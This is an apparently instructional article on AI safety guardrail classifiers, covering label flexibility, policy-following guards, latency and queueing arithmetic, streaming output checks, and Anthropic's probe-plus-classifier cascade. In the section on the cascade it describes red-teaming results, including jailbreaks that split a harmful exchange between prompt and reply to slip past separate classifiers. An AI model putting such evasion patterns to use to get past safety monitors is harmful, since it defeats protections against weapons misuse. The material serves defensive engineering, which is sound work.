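In principle, a developer could give GLiNER Guard any label. Minko and colleagues tested this on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions that a model must sort into 77 intents. The uni-encoder was right only 8% of the time and the bi-encoder 1%, which is about the rate of random guessing. Omni scored 59% and GLiNER2 itself 70%. The pattern was similar on movie reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative, where the bi-encoder's 50% was no better than chance.

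The uni-encoder and Omni take the same kind of input, so the format can't explain the difference. Unlike the compact versions, Omni started from a model that had already learned to match many kinds of labels to text. Safety training then reduced that ability.

GLiGuard started from an ordinary pretrained encoder, not GLiNER2's weights, so it may have the same weakness as the compact versions. Zaratiana and colleagues claim flexibility only for combinations of the tasks they trained it on, and list other sets of labels as future work. If the shop added a label called "promises a refund", it would have to test whether GLiGuard could apply it correctly.

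### Guards that take a written policy

Some decoder models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, can enforce a policy that the developer writes and includes in the input. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from labeled examples. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when harms are new or changing fast, when the subject is subtle and small classifiers handle it badly, when developers have too few examples to train a classifier, or when a good explanation matters more than speed.

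OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the model received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The 120-billion-parameter version succeeded 46.3% of the time and the 20-billion version 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking. Accuracy on individual policies is higher, because a single error counts as a failure for the whole text. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if each text came with five and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better.

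A guard can read a policy without writing out its reasoning. In August 2026, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter decoder that answers one yes-or-no question about a text or image. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that the same content may be fine in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform, so no fixed list of harms suits both. The developer supplies context, including how strict to be, then a question such as "Does this reply promise a refund?" and then the text.

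Shieldstral runs once and compares its scores for the next token being "yes" or "no":

*s* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no)).

This is the same softmax that GLiGuard uses for safety, and the developer can apply a threshold to the result.

The technical report *Shieldstral* (2026) describes how Mistral taught the model to answer the specific question it is given instead of flagging anything harmful. An LLM rewrote harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. For example, a text about burning down a house with people inside appears in training with two questions. The correct answer is "yes" for the one about physical violence and "no" for the one about a related harm.

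Mistral then tested the model on a separately designed list of harms, whose names and boundaries differed from those in the training data. An early version trained only on public safety data caught 46% of violations in a validation set built on this list. Adding the rewritten texts raised that to 95% but lowered precision from 91% to 76%. The final model, which combines the weights of several versions, scored an F1 of 91.3 on the test set, compared with 94.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On ordinary text benchmarks, both models average 84.9.

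Most of the flexibility therefore seems to come from reading the policy and from suitable training, since a model that outputs one token performs nearly as well as one that writes a long argument. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of reasoning, because gpt-oss-safeguard is also nearly seven times as large. The test questions were also short, and a real refund policy, with time limits and exceptions, might widen the gap. Other languages might widen it too. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* reports 70.3 for Shieldstral and 83.9 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

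Mistral also advises asking Shieldstral about one policy at a time, so getting 14 separate harm scores takes 14 runs, whereas GLiGuard needs one. The runs can't share much computation, because the question comes before the text and a decoder's representation of the text depends on what precedes it. A developer can instead list all the harms in the context and ask whether the text is unsafe, but this gives only one overall score.

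A guard without this kind of training can do badly when the policy changes. *UniGuard* replaced the written verdict of the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, with a scoring layer. It trained the model on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several forms, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. F1 rose by 60.5 points on one benchmark of written policies and by 18.3 on another.

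The researchers also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Every public guard they tested had an error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input. A threshold that works for the shop's old policy may therefore fail on a new one, even if the guard can take the new policy as input.

### What written reasoning adds

Na tested whether reasoning makes a guard more accurate by training the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways on the same 127,465 examples. One version learned to write its reasoning before its verdict, and its average F1 score was 81.35. The other learned to write only the verdict and averaged 81.42. A 395-million-parameter encoder trained on the same labels averaged 82.90.

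According to Na, the model has settled on its verdict before it starts writing its argument. When he had the reasoning guard write the argument several times and took the majority verdict, the answer changed for only 5% of inputs. This is weak evidence, since a model that reasoned well would also keep reaching the same answer. More persuasively, he trained a small classifier to read the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the argument, then applied it to earlier states. The classifier's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 near the start and 0.67 at the end.

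Reasoning also made the scores less useful. With thresholds set so that each guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text, the encoder caught 44.8% of harmful text and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. After writing an argument that a message is harmful, a model gives the word "harmful" a probability close to 1. The scores bunch near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to set a threshold that separates clear cases from doubtful ones. Even the encoder's recall is far below the 95% that the shop's imaginary classifier achieves at the same false positive rate, though benchmark texts are harder than most customers' messages.

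These results cover standard moderation tasks and reasoning guards of up to 3 billion parameters, but not policies that a developer writes. Na expects reasoning to help when a decision takes several steps. For example, the shop might allow refunds within 30 days, except on custom orders, and require a manager's approval above $100. A developer can write such a policy in minutes, but training an encoder to apply it takes labeled examples. Na's encoder needed about 32,000 to come within a point of the reasoning guard on standard tasks.

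The other benefit is an explanation that a person can check, though it may not be the real reason for the verdict. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content or fail to reflect the policy the model received. YuFeng-XGuard gives its verdict in the first token and writes an explanation afterward only if the developer wants one. This saves time on most messages, but the explanation can't have influenced the verdict because it comes later.

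*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a compromise, LR-Guard, which keeps its reasoning in the model's internal states and reconstructs it as text on request. Its performance depends heavily on the training data. A version trained on ToxicChat scores 83.7 on that benchmark, while versions trained on two other safety datasets score about 70. In Na's experiment with the Llama model, removing the reasoning changed F1 by less than 0.1 points.

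## How much delay does each design add?

A guardrail usually makes customers wait longer for an answer. Suppose the online shop has three jailbreak detectors: a small one that takes 30 ms, a medium one that takes 60 ms and a large one that takes 150 ms. If these times never vary, the delay they add depends only on how the shop connects the detectors.

When *n* checks run in series, their delays add up:

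*T* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ.

When they run in parallel, the customer waits for the slowest:

*T* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ).

In an escalation cascade, the first check reads every message and the second reads only a share *e*, the escalation rate. The average delay is

*T* = *t*₁ + *e* · *t*₂.

| Arrangement | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| All three in series | 240 ms | 240 ms |
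| All three in parallel | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Small, then large for 10% of messages | 45 ms | 180 ms |
| Small, then medium for 10%, then large for 3% | 40.5 ms | 240 ms |

A series of blocking checks stops as soon as one check blocks a message, but this saves little time because almost every message passes. If the small detector runs first and flags 1.1% of messages, skipping the other two checks saves an average of 2.3 ms per message.

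A cascade has a lower average delay than running the second check on everything if *e* is below 1 − *t*₁/*t*₂. With detectors that take 30 and 150 ms, the cascade is faster if the shop escalates fewer than 80% of its messages. If the first check is slower than the second, the cascade is slower at any escalation rate, which is why GuardChain's pipeline was slower than its neural network alone.

In the cascade, one message in ten goes through both the small and the large detector, which takes 180 ms. The cascade's P99 is therefore 180 ms, compared with 150 ms for the large detector alone. A cascade does not help a team meet a P99 latency target unless fewer than 1% of requests are escalated.

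The figure for parallel checks is for detectors that each run on their own hardware. If all three share one GPU, they compete for it, and the delay can rise back toward 240 ms.

### Slow requests

Real delays vary, and averages say little about the slowest ones. Suppose the shop runs five checks in parallel and their delays are independent. Each check exceeds its own P99 on 1% of requests, so the share of requests on which at least one of them does is

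1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

The calculation is the same as the one for false positives, where five checks with 1% rates gave a combined rate of 4.9%. A customer who sends ten messages in a conversation has a 39% chance of encountering at least one slow check. To bring the share of slow requests back to 1%, each check would have to finish on time for 99.8% of requests.

The average wait also grows, even though no single check has become slower. Suppose each of the five checks takes 30 ms for 98% of requests and 300 ms for the rest, an average of 35 ms. When they run in parallel, nearly 10% of requests have at least one check that takes 300 ms, and the average wait is 56 ms. Taking the largest of the five averages would give only 35 ms, so the formula for parallel checks has to be applied to each request before averaging.

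If the checks share a server, their slow moments tend to coincide. Fewer requests are then slow, closer to 1% than to 4.9%.

A check that exceeds its time limit returns no verdict. If the shop set the limit for each of its five checks at that check's P99, 4.9% of requests would be missing at least one verdict. Failing open would let those requests through partly unscreened, while failing closed would block about five times as many harmless customers as a classifier with a 1% false positive rate. A single-pass classifier that replaces all five checks has only one time limit to meet.

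### Reading is quick, writing is slow

Zaratiana and colleagues timed GLiGuard and three generative guards on one NVIDIA A100, a data-center GPU. They sent one text at a time and recorded the median delay.

| Guard | Parameters | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 26 ms | 32 ms | 73 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 85 ms | 138 ms | 314 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 421 ms | 428 ms | 454 ms |
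| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 426 ms | 428 ms | 486 ms |

GLiGuard is more than 16 times as fast as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on the shortest texts and less than 7 times as fast on the longest, but the difference in milliseconds hardly changes, from 400 ms at 64 tokens to 413 ms at 1,024. Processing the extra 960 tokens adds about the same time for both models, 47 ms for GLiGuard and 60 ms for Qwen3Guard. Nearly all of GLiGuard's speed advantage therefore comes from not generating a written answer.

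The other two rows support this. Halving the size of Qwen3Guard saves almost no time, since both sizes generate the same kind of structured answer. ShieldGemma is more than three times as large as the bigger Qwen3Guard but five times as fast on short texts, because it generates a single yes-or-no token. So the length of a guard's answer can matter more than the size of the model. Size matters more as texts get longer. At 1,024 tokens, ShieldGemma takes 314 ms and loses most of its lead over Qwen3Guard.

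Minko and colleagues also timed single requests on an A100, and their results show how much of the usual speed gap between encoders and decoders comes from generating output tokens. GLiNER Guard's uni-encoder took 20 ms. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter decoder that generates three separate judgments, took 744 ms. YuFeng-XGuard, an 8-billion-parameter decoder that gives its verdict in the first token, took 51 ms. The encoder was 37 times as fast as WildGuard but only about 2.5 times as fast as YuFeng-XGuard. A team that wants a decoder's accuracy can get much of the encoder's speed by choosing a decoder that gives its verdict in the first token.

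Both sets of timings come from developers testing their own models against rivals. Zaratiana and colleagues' setup probably favors GLiGuard, because they ran the decoders through a general-purpose function in Hugging Face's Transformers library, while companies with heavy traffic tend to use faster serving software. Some of their numbers also look inconsistent. In a separate throughput test on 256-token texts, ShieldGemma handled 11.3 texts a second one at a time, or 88 ms each, but the latency test gives 138 ms. GLiGuard is still faster than the decoders, though the exact ratio is unreliable.

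Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* used the faster kind of serving software, vLLM and SGLang, on newer B200-class GPUs. The company ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested. It timed 450 prompts per model after 20 warm-up requests, running most of the models on its own machines. OpenAI's moderation model is available only as a hosted service, so its time includes network delay and isn't directly comparable with the others. Like the two sets of developers, Artificial Analysis sent one request at a time, so it didn't measure the delay when many customers send requests at once.

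### Many customers at once

A guard that takes 20 ms per message can handle at most 50 messages a second if it processes them one by one. Messages don't arrive evenly, so some find the guard busy and have to queue. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from arrival to verdict is

*W* = *s* / (1 − *u*),

where *s* is the average processing time and *u* is the share of the time that the guard is busy. The next table applies this to a guard with an average processing time of 20 ms.

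| Messages per second | Guard is busy | Average delay | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24% | 26 ms | 120 ms |
| 25 | 50% | 40 ms | 180 ms |
| 40 | 80% | 100 ms | 460 ms |
| 48 | 96% | 500 ms | 2,300 ms |

In the model, messages arrive at random and processing times vary widely. A real guard's processing times vary less, so its queues would be shorter, but the delay would still rise steeply as the guard neared capacity.

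If the shop's million requests arrive over one day, the guard receives about 12 a second, and queueing adds only a few milliseconds on average. During a sale, traffic might rise to five times that, or 60 requests a second. The guard can't process requests that fast, so the queue grows until the sale ends or requests start to time out.

The usual remedy is batching, in which the GPU processes several messages together. This is efficient because a GPU can do many calculations at once, and a single short message leaves most of it idle. In Zaratiana and colleagues' throughput test, GLiGuard handled 34 texts a second one at a time and 253 a second in batches of 16, about seven times as many. A batch took 63 ms, compared with 29 ms for a single text, so each text waited about twice as long.

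The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard processed 2.5 texts a second one at a time, 14 in batches of eight and 19 in batches of 16. To keep up with even the shop's ordinary load of 12 messages a second, it would need either batches of about eight, each taking roughly 570 ms, or several GPUs. The 4-billion-parameter version stayed at about 2.3 texts a second whatever the batch size, which suggests that the benchmark wasn't batching its inputs.

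Minko and colleagues tested GLiNER Guard under concurrent load, again on one A100. Their server collected messages into batches of up to 64 and waited no more than 50 ms for a batch to fill. With its fastest software, the uni-encoder handled 193.6 requests a second without errors. The median delay was 480 ms, the 95th percentile 750 ms and the 99th percentile 900 ms. The same model takes 20 ms when a request arrives alone.

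Batch size probably explains most of the difference. At 193.6 requests a second, the server would finish a full batch of 64 about every 330 ms. An average request would wait 165 ms for the current batch to finish and another 330 ms for its own. The total, 495 ms, is close to the measured median. A smaller limit on batch size would reduce both the delay and the number of requests the GPU could handle.

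The 480 ms delay therefore applies to a server close to its limit. About 93 requests must have been in progress at any moment, since 193.6 requests arrived each second and each took about 0.48 seconds. The shop gets only 12 requests a second, so its delays would be much nearer to 20 ms on an ordinary day.

How a model does alone is a poor guide to how it will do in a crowd. The general-purpose GLiNER2 Multi takes 21 ms for a lone request, almost the same as GLiNER Guard. Under load its P99 was 1,400 ms, against GLiNER Guard's 900 ms. The serving software matters as well:

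| Software | GLiNER Guard: requests per second | GLiNER Guard: P99 | GLiNER2 Multi: requests per second | GLiNER2 Multi: P99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 148.2 | 1,700 ms | 83.7 | 2,400 ms |
| ONNX with CUDA | 170.6 | 1,000 ms | 90.8 | 2,100 ms |
| ONNX with TensorRT | 193.6 | 900 ms | 122.6 | 1,400 ms |

Switching GLiNER Guard from PyTorch to TensorRT nearly halves its P99 latency without changing the model's design. With PyTorch, 13% of requests to GLiNER2 Multi failed or timed out.

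### Renting a decision model

A team without a GPU can pay an outside service to classify its messages. One option is a decision model, which answers a developer's questions with probabilities instead of text. These models spread quickly in the autumn of 2026, and *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists five, including TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API.

Jev answers in roughly 100 to 500 ms and costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026). At that price, checking a million messages of 300 tokens each would cost $12.60. Even 100 ms is longer than GLiGuard takes to check 1,024 tokens on an idle GPU, but with Jev the shop wouldn't have to keep a GPU running. TypeSafe has published no model card or benchmark scores. According to its documentation, Jev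 can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic, so if the shop allows refunds within 30 days, its own software would have to check whether the customer is in time.

In October, Red Hat published *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), which compares Jev with the company's own guardrails on safety, cost and delay. Red Hat has an interest in the outcome because it offers NeMo Guardrails as part of its OpenShift AI product. Geada, one of Cyril's two co-authors, also writes Red Hat's guides for guardrail developers. One of these guides, *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (Geada, 2026), shows how to test a guardrail configuration on well-known risk datasets.

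The choice of threshold can bias any comparison of this kind. Saha and a co-author noticed that people often leave a decision model's threshold at the default of 0.5 without checking whether it suits their task, which can greatly reduce performance. A vendor that tunes its own guardrail's threshold but leaves a rival's at 0.5 would get a flattering result without doing anything visibly wrong. Where delay is measured also matters, because a hosted model's delay includes network time and a local guard's may not.

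### Running input checks while the LLM works

Customers notice a guardrail's delay only if it makes them wait longer than they would for the LLM alone. Suppose the shop's LLM takes 400 ms to produce its first word. If the shop runs its three detectors in parallel before starting the LLM, the customer waits 150 + 400 = 550 ms. If the detectors and the LLM start together, the first word can appear after max(150, 400) = 400 ms, and the guardrail adds no delay. NVIDIA's IORails engine can work this way.

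The software still has to hold back the LLM's output until the verdict arrives, so if one detector is slow and takes 900 ms, the customer waits that long.

The shop also pays for drafts that it throws away. This expense is small on ordinary traffic, because the detectors block only about 1% of messages. An attacker could run up a larger bill by sending thousands of messages that the detectors block, since the LLM starts work on every one.

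The more serious risk is that the LLM reads a message, and may act on it, before anything has checked it. A team that starts the LLM early should therefore mask personal data first, and hold back both text and tool calls, such as issuing a refund, until the check is done.

Another way to save time is to run the guard only once, after the LLM replies. Artificial Analysis points out that a guard can score a prompt and its reply in the same call. The drawback is that every harmful prompt reaches the LLM, and the guard can't flag it until the reply is ready.

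In some applications the delay is too small to be worth hiding. The blogger zihaoliu, in *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, called the delay from NeMo Guardrails negligible but found that the guardrails raised the average number of tokens per request by 65%, from 656 to 1,084. Each request included an input check, a reply and an output check. The extra tokens cost money, even if a yes-or-no check adds little time to a reply that takes several seconds to write. A setup with more LLM calls, like the six-call example earlier, could give a very different result. NVIDIA's evaluation tool for NeMo Guardrails reports delay, token use and how often the application complies with its policies, so a team can measure its own configuration.

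### Checking a reply as it streams

The delay from an output check is harder to hide. Say the LLM writes 50 tokens a second, a reply has 400 tokens and the output check takes 50 ms. Without a check, the first word appears after 0.4 seconds. If the check needs the whole reply, the customer sees nothing for 8.4 seconds. The check takes only 50 ms of that, and the rest is spent waiting for the LLM to finish.

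Checking the reply in chunks shortens the user's wait. But a check usually needs the earlier text to interpret the new chunk, and the time spent rereading that text accumulates over the reply.

| The shop checks | First text appears after | Tokens read, if each check rereads the whole reply so far |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reply | 8.4 s | 400 |
| Chunks of 200 tokens | 4.4 s | 600 |
| Chunks of 20 tokens | 0.8 s | 4,200 |

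NeMo Guardrails limits the rereading by carrying over only the end of the previous chunk. With its default settings, the checks on this reply would read 450 tokens in total. But a check can't connect a sentence with anything before the carried-over text.

A decoder reads from left to right, so its representation of earlier tokens stays the same when new ones arrive. The software can store that work and process each token only once. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the version of Qwen3Guard that scores a reply token by token, would therefore read only 400 tokens for the shop's reply. An encoder such as GLiGuard has to start again from the beginning with each new chunk, because the new tokens change its representation of the earlier ones.

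A guard that scores each token has 20 ms per token if the reply is generated at 50 tokens a second. If it takes longer, the shop must either delay the text or show some of it unchecked. The guard also applies its threshold 400 times to a 400-token reply, so even a low error rate per token can interrupt too many replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless token in 10,000 and the errors were independent, it would interrupt 3.9% of harmless replies of that length. The true figure should be lower because scores for neighboring tokens tend to rise and fall together. Requiring several flags in a row would prevent some of these interruptions but let a few more tokens through.

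A guard that scores an unfinished reply also has to judge sentences before they end. The shop's assistant might write, "We will refund you in full if the courier confirms the loss." The first six words look just like the false promise the shop wants to stop. If the guard waits for the rest and the sentence ends after "full", the customer has already read the promise.

Holding each chunk until it passes the check is safer, and the customer may notice the delay only once. People read far more slowly than 50 tokens a second, so the software has usually checked the next chunk before the customer finishes the first. The shop could therefore make the first chunk short, perhaps a sentence or two, and later ones longer. The reply would then start in about a second, and each later check would cover more text.

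## When does a multi-stage system do better than one model?

GuardChain's three-stage pipeline was less accurate than the better of its two classifiers alone. Anthropic got a better result with a cascade that protects its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes four versions of the system, each of which Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack. The classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

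The red-teamers tried to make the guarded model answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to at least six, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to the first system | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
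| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

### One classifier for both sides of a conversation

Anthropic's original design used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the reply without access to the prompt. Anthropic reports that this cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased compute by 23.7%. But attackers learned to spread a harmful exchange across the prompt and the reply so that neither looked harmful alone.

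Such disguises also make the guarded model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because the difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's capability less.

The team's solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt first. As the LLM generates its reply, the classifier judges the reply together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time, reusing its earlier computation on the prompt. The team used its existing input classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, instead of training a new one. Compute rose by 50% because this model is larger than the one that previously read the replies.

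The rate of serious vulnerabilities was about half as high with the exchange classifier as with the original system. Four attacks on the original system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

In this first step, one model did better than the original system's two, neither of which had the information it needed.

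### Adding a cheaper first stage

The team next put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags, with a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. About 10% of traffic went to the second stage.

The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one. Compared with running the large classifier on everything, the cascade costs

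1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Escalating fewer requests would therefore save little. Even if none reached the second stage, the total would fall only from 0.43 to 0.33. To reduce it much further, the team needed a first stage that added far less to it.

### A probe inside the guarded model

As an LLM processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally discards afterward. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. The LLM has already done the expensive work of interpreting the conversation, so the probe only has to multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results:

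*z*ₜ = **v** · **a**ₜ + *b*.

Here **a**ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, **v** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A high score *z*ₜ means the conversation looks harmful at that point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would take about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

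The probe also gets the full context without having to process it separately. The LLM processes the prompt before it generates the reply, so its activations at each word of the reply reflect both.

The probe is harder to train than to run because the training data has one label for each conversation, but the probe has to give a score at every token, including those before anything harmful appears. The team made two changes to deal with this.

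The first change is to average the scores over the last 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

A single odd word then can't trigger a flag. In live use, the software replaces this with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because that requires storing only one number.

The second change is to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Suppose two conversations start with the same innocent chemistry question, and only one of them turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe toward a score of 50% on the shared opening, since half the conversations that begin this way have the label "harmful". The team instead weights each token's loss *ℓ*ₜ by how harmful the probe already thinks the text is:

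*L* = Σₜ *q*ₜ*ℓ*ₜ, where *q*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ).

Suppose the probe gives smoothed scores of −3, −2 and 4 at three points in a harmful conversation. The weights are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997, so the loss depends almost entirely on the last point. It is 0.03, compared with 1.7 if all three points counted equally, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless. If the whole conversation was harmless, the same scores give a loss of 4.0, because the confident flag at the end was wrong. A large penalty for a single false flag suits a guard that interrupts the reply as soon as it flags anything.

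Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 conversations from red-teamers whose work they hadn't used in training. They set every classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the small classifier from the first cascade and almost as well as the large one, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting made the probe miss more attacks, and removing both made it miss the most.

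Averaging the probe's score with the large classifier's worked better still, and it also beat averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers, which takes more compute. The two separate classifiers tended to rank the same attacks as suspicious, while the probe's ranking differed more. The team chose the best weights using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

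### The final system

In the final version, the probe reads every conversation and escalates those that score above a threshold to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The software then combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

If the probe gives a conversation a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, which corresponds to a probability of 44%. If the probe's score were 6, the combined score would be 1.95, or a probability of 88%. Because these scores have no upper limit, unlike probabilities, one extreme score can outweigh the other.

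The team ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month as a shadow deployment, which recorded verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the online shop would escalate 55,000 of its million requests and refuse 500, so more than 99% of the escalated requests would go through.

The final system refuses 0.05% of traffic, which Anthropic describes as 87% lower than the 0.38% its original classifiers refused. But Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design for their comparison, and that version refused only 0.073%, so the drop from it is 32%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier and the first cascade did. Some of its refusals will be correct, since the 0.05% includes any real attacks in the traffic.

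### How much of the gain comes from the cascade?

The final system uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute, but part of that saving comes from newer models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the updated second-stage classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three. Running it on everything would then use 50% as much compute as the original system. The compute used by the two cascades suggests a figure nearer 64%, since 0.43 × 64% is about 28% and 0.055 × 64% is 3.5%. On either figure, newer models account for a two- to threefold saving. Adding a small LLM as a first stage roughly halves compute again, while adding a probe instead cuts it by a factor of 14 to 18.

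The evidence on robustness is weaker, because the red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no harder to break than the original, a difference as large as 13 vulnerabilities to 1 would still occur by chance about 15% of the time, given the number of attempts on each. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger, since the three systems that use them had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. That is less than half the original system's rate, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The differences among those three systems are too small to rank them.

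The guarded model also changed between tests, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first to Opus 4 in the next two and Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Before testing the first cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers practice questions with grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These three changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the later results more impressive. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so red-teamers may have had less reason to report some of those attacks.

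The bounty program also missed some attacks. No participant got all eight answers out of the first cascade, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. No participant did this with the final system either, in about 1,700 hours of attempts.

The red-teamers also never attacked the Haiku 4.5 classifier on its own, so their results can't show whether adding a first stage made the system easier to get past. In the test on 7,000 recorded conversations, the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than the classifier alone, at the same rate of false alarms and with about a hundredth of the compute. This is the best evidence that Anthropic's cascade beats a single model, but it is limited because the recorded attackers were trying to beat other systems.

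### A cascade that saves no time

Minko and colleagues tried to improve GLiNER Guard, an encoder model, by building a cascade. When GLiNER Guard's confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to YuFeng-XGuard, the 8-billion-parameter guard that outperformed it in their comparison. They tested the cascade on PolyGuard, the multilingual benchmark on which GLiNER Guard did worst.

| Guard | Prompts escalated | F1, prompts | Replies escalated | F1, replies |
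|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard uni-encoder alone | 0% | 66.2 | 0% | 49.1 |
| Cascade, threshold 0.95 | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 |
| Cascade, threshold 0.99 | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 100% | 85.8 | 100% | 79.2 |

The cascade improves greatly on the encoder but never catches up with the larger guard. For requests that arrive one at a time, the encoder takes 20 ms and YuFeng-XGuard takes 51 ms. With 62% of prompts escalated, the average delay is

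20 + 0.62 × 51 = 52 ms.

The multi-stage system would take as long as the larger guard alone, and its F1 would be almost five points lower. If it escalates 43% of inputs, average latency falls to 42 ms, but F1 is more than eight points lower.

The encoder's confidence is a poor guide to which prompts should be escalated to the other guard. Escalating 62% of prompts closes 76% of the F1 gap between the two guards, while escalating the same number at random would close very roughly 62%. Even with the threshold at 0.99, many of the encoder's mistakes are not escalated, because it is more than 99% confident in them.

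The comparison puts the cascade at a greater disadvantage than ordinary use would. Benchmarks contain far more harmful and borderline text than a shop's traffic, so the shop would probably escalate much less than 62%. The encoder would also do relatively better on a busy server, since it handles large batches well and has less than a fiftieth as many parameters as the larger guard. If compute depended only on the number of parameters, the cascade would use 64% as much as the larger guard. Minko and colleagues recommend the cascade for high-volume traffic, and it beats WildGuard on prompts and replies.

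### What a cascade needs

A cascade can be more accurate than its second stage alone because the first stage lets the team lower the second stage's threshold.

Suppose the shop's large classifier, running alone, catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. With a lower threshold, it would catch 98% but wrongly flag 5%, which is too many. The shop then adds a first stage that flags 10% of harmless messages, and blocks a message only if both classifiers flag it.

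| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Large classifier alone, normal threshold | 95% | 1% |
| Large classifier alone, lower threshold | 98% | 5% |
| Cascade: first stage catches 99%, errors independent | 97% | 0.5% |
| Cascade: first stage catches 90%, errors independent | 88% | 0.5% |
| Cascade: first stage catches 99%, both make the same false alarms | 97% | 5% |

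The first cascade in the table beats the large classifier at its normal threshold on both measures. The second cascade falls short because its first stage misses too many attacks, and the third because both classifiers raise the same false alarms. So the first stage needs high recall, and its errors need to differ from the second stage's.

Both stages also need to see enough of the conversation. If the first stage reads only the reply, an attack that looks harmful only next to its prompt never reaches the second stage, so giving the second stage the whole conversation doesn't help catch it.

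Cost savings depend on the escalation rate and the price difference between the stages, following the same rule as time savings but with prices in place of delays. The next table gives costs relative to running the second stage on everything.

| Cascade | First stage | Escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, small LLM first | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Anthropic, probe first | Almost 0 | 5.5% | 0.06 |
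| GLiNER Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, by delay | 0.39 | 62% | 1.01 |
| GLiNER Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, by parameters | 0.02 | 62% | 0.64 |

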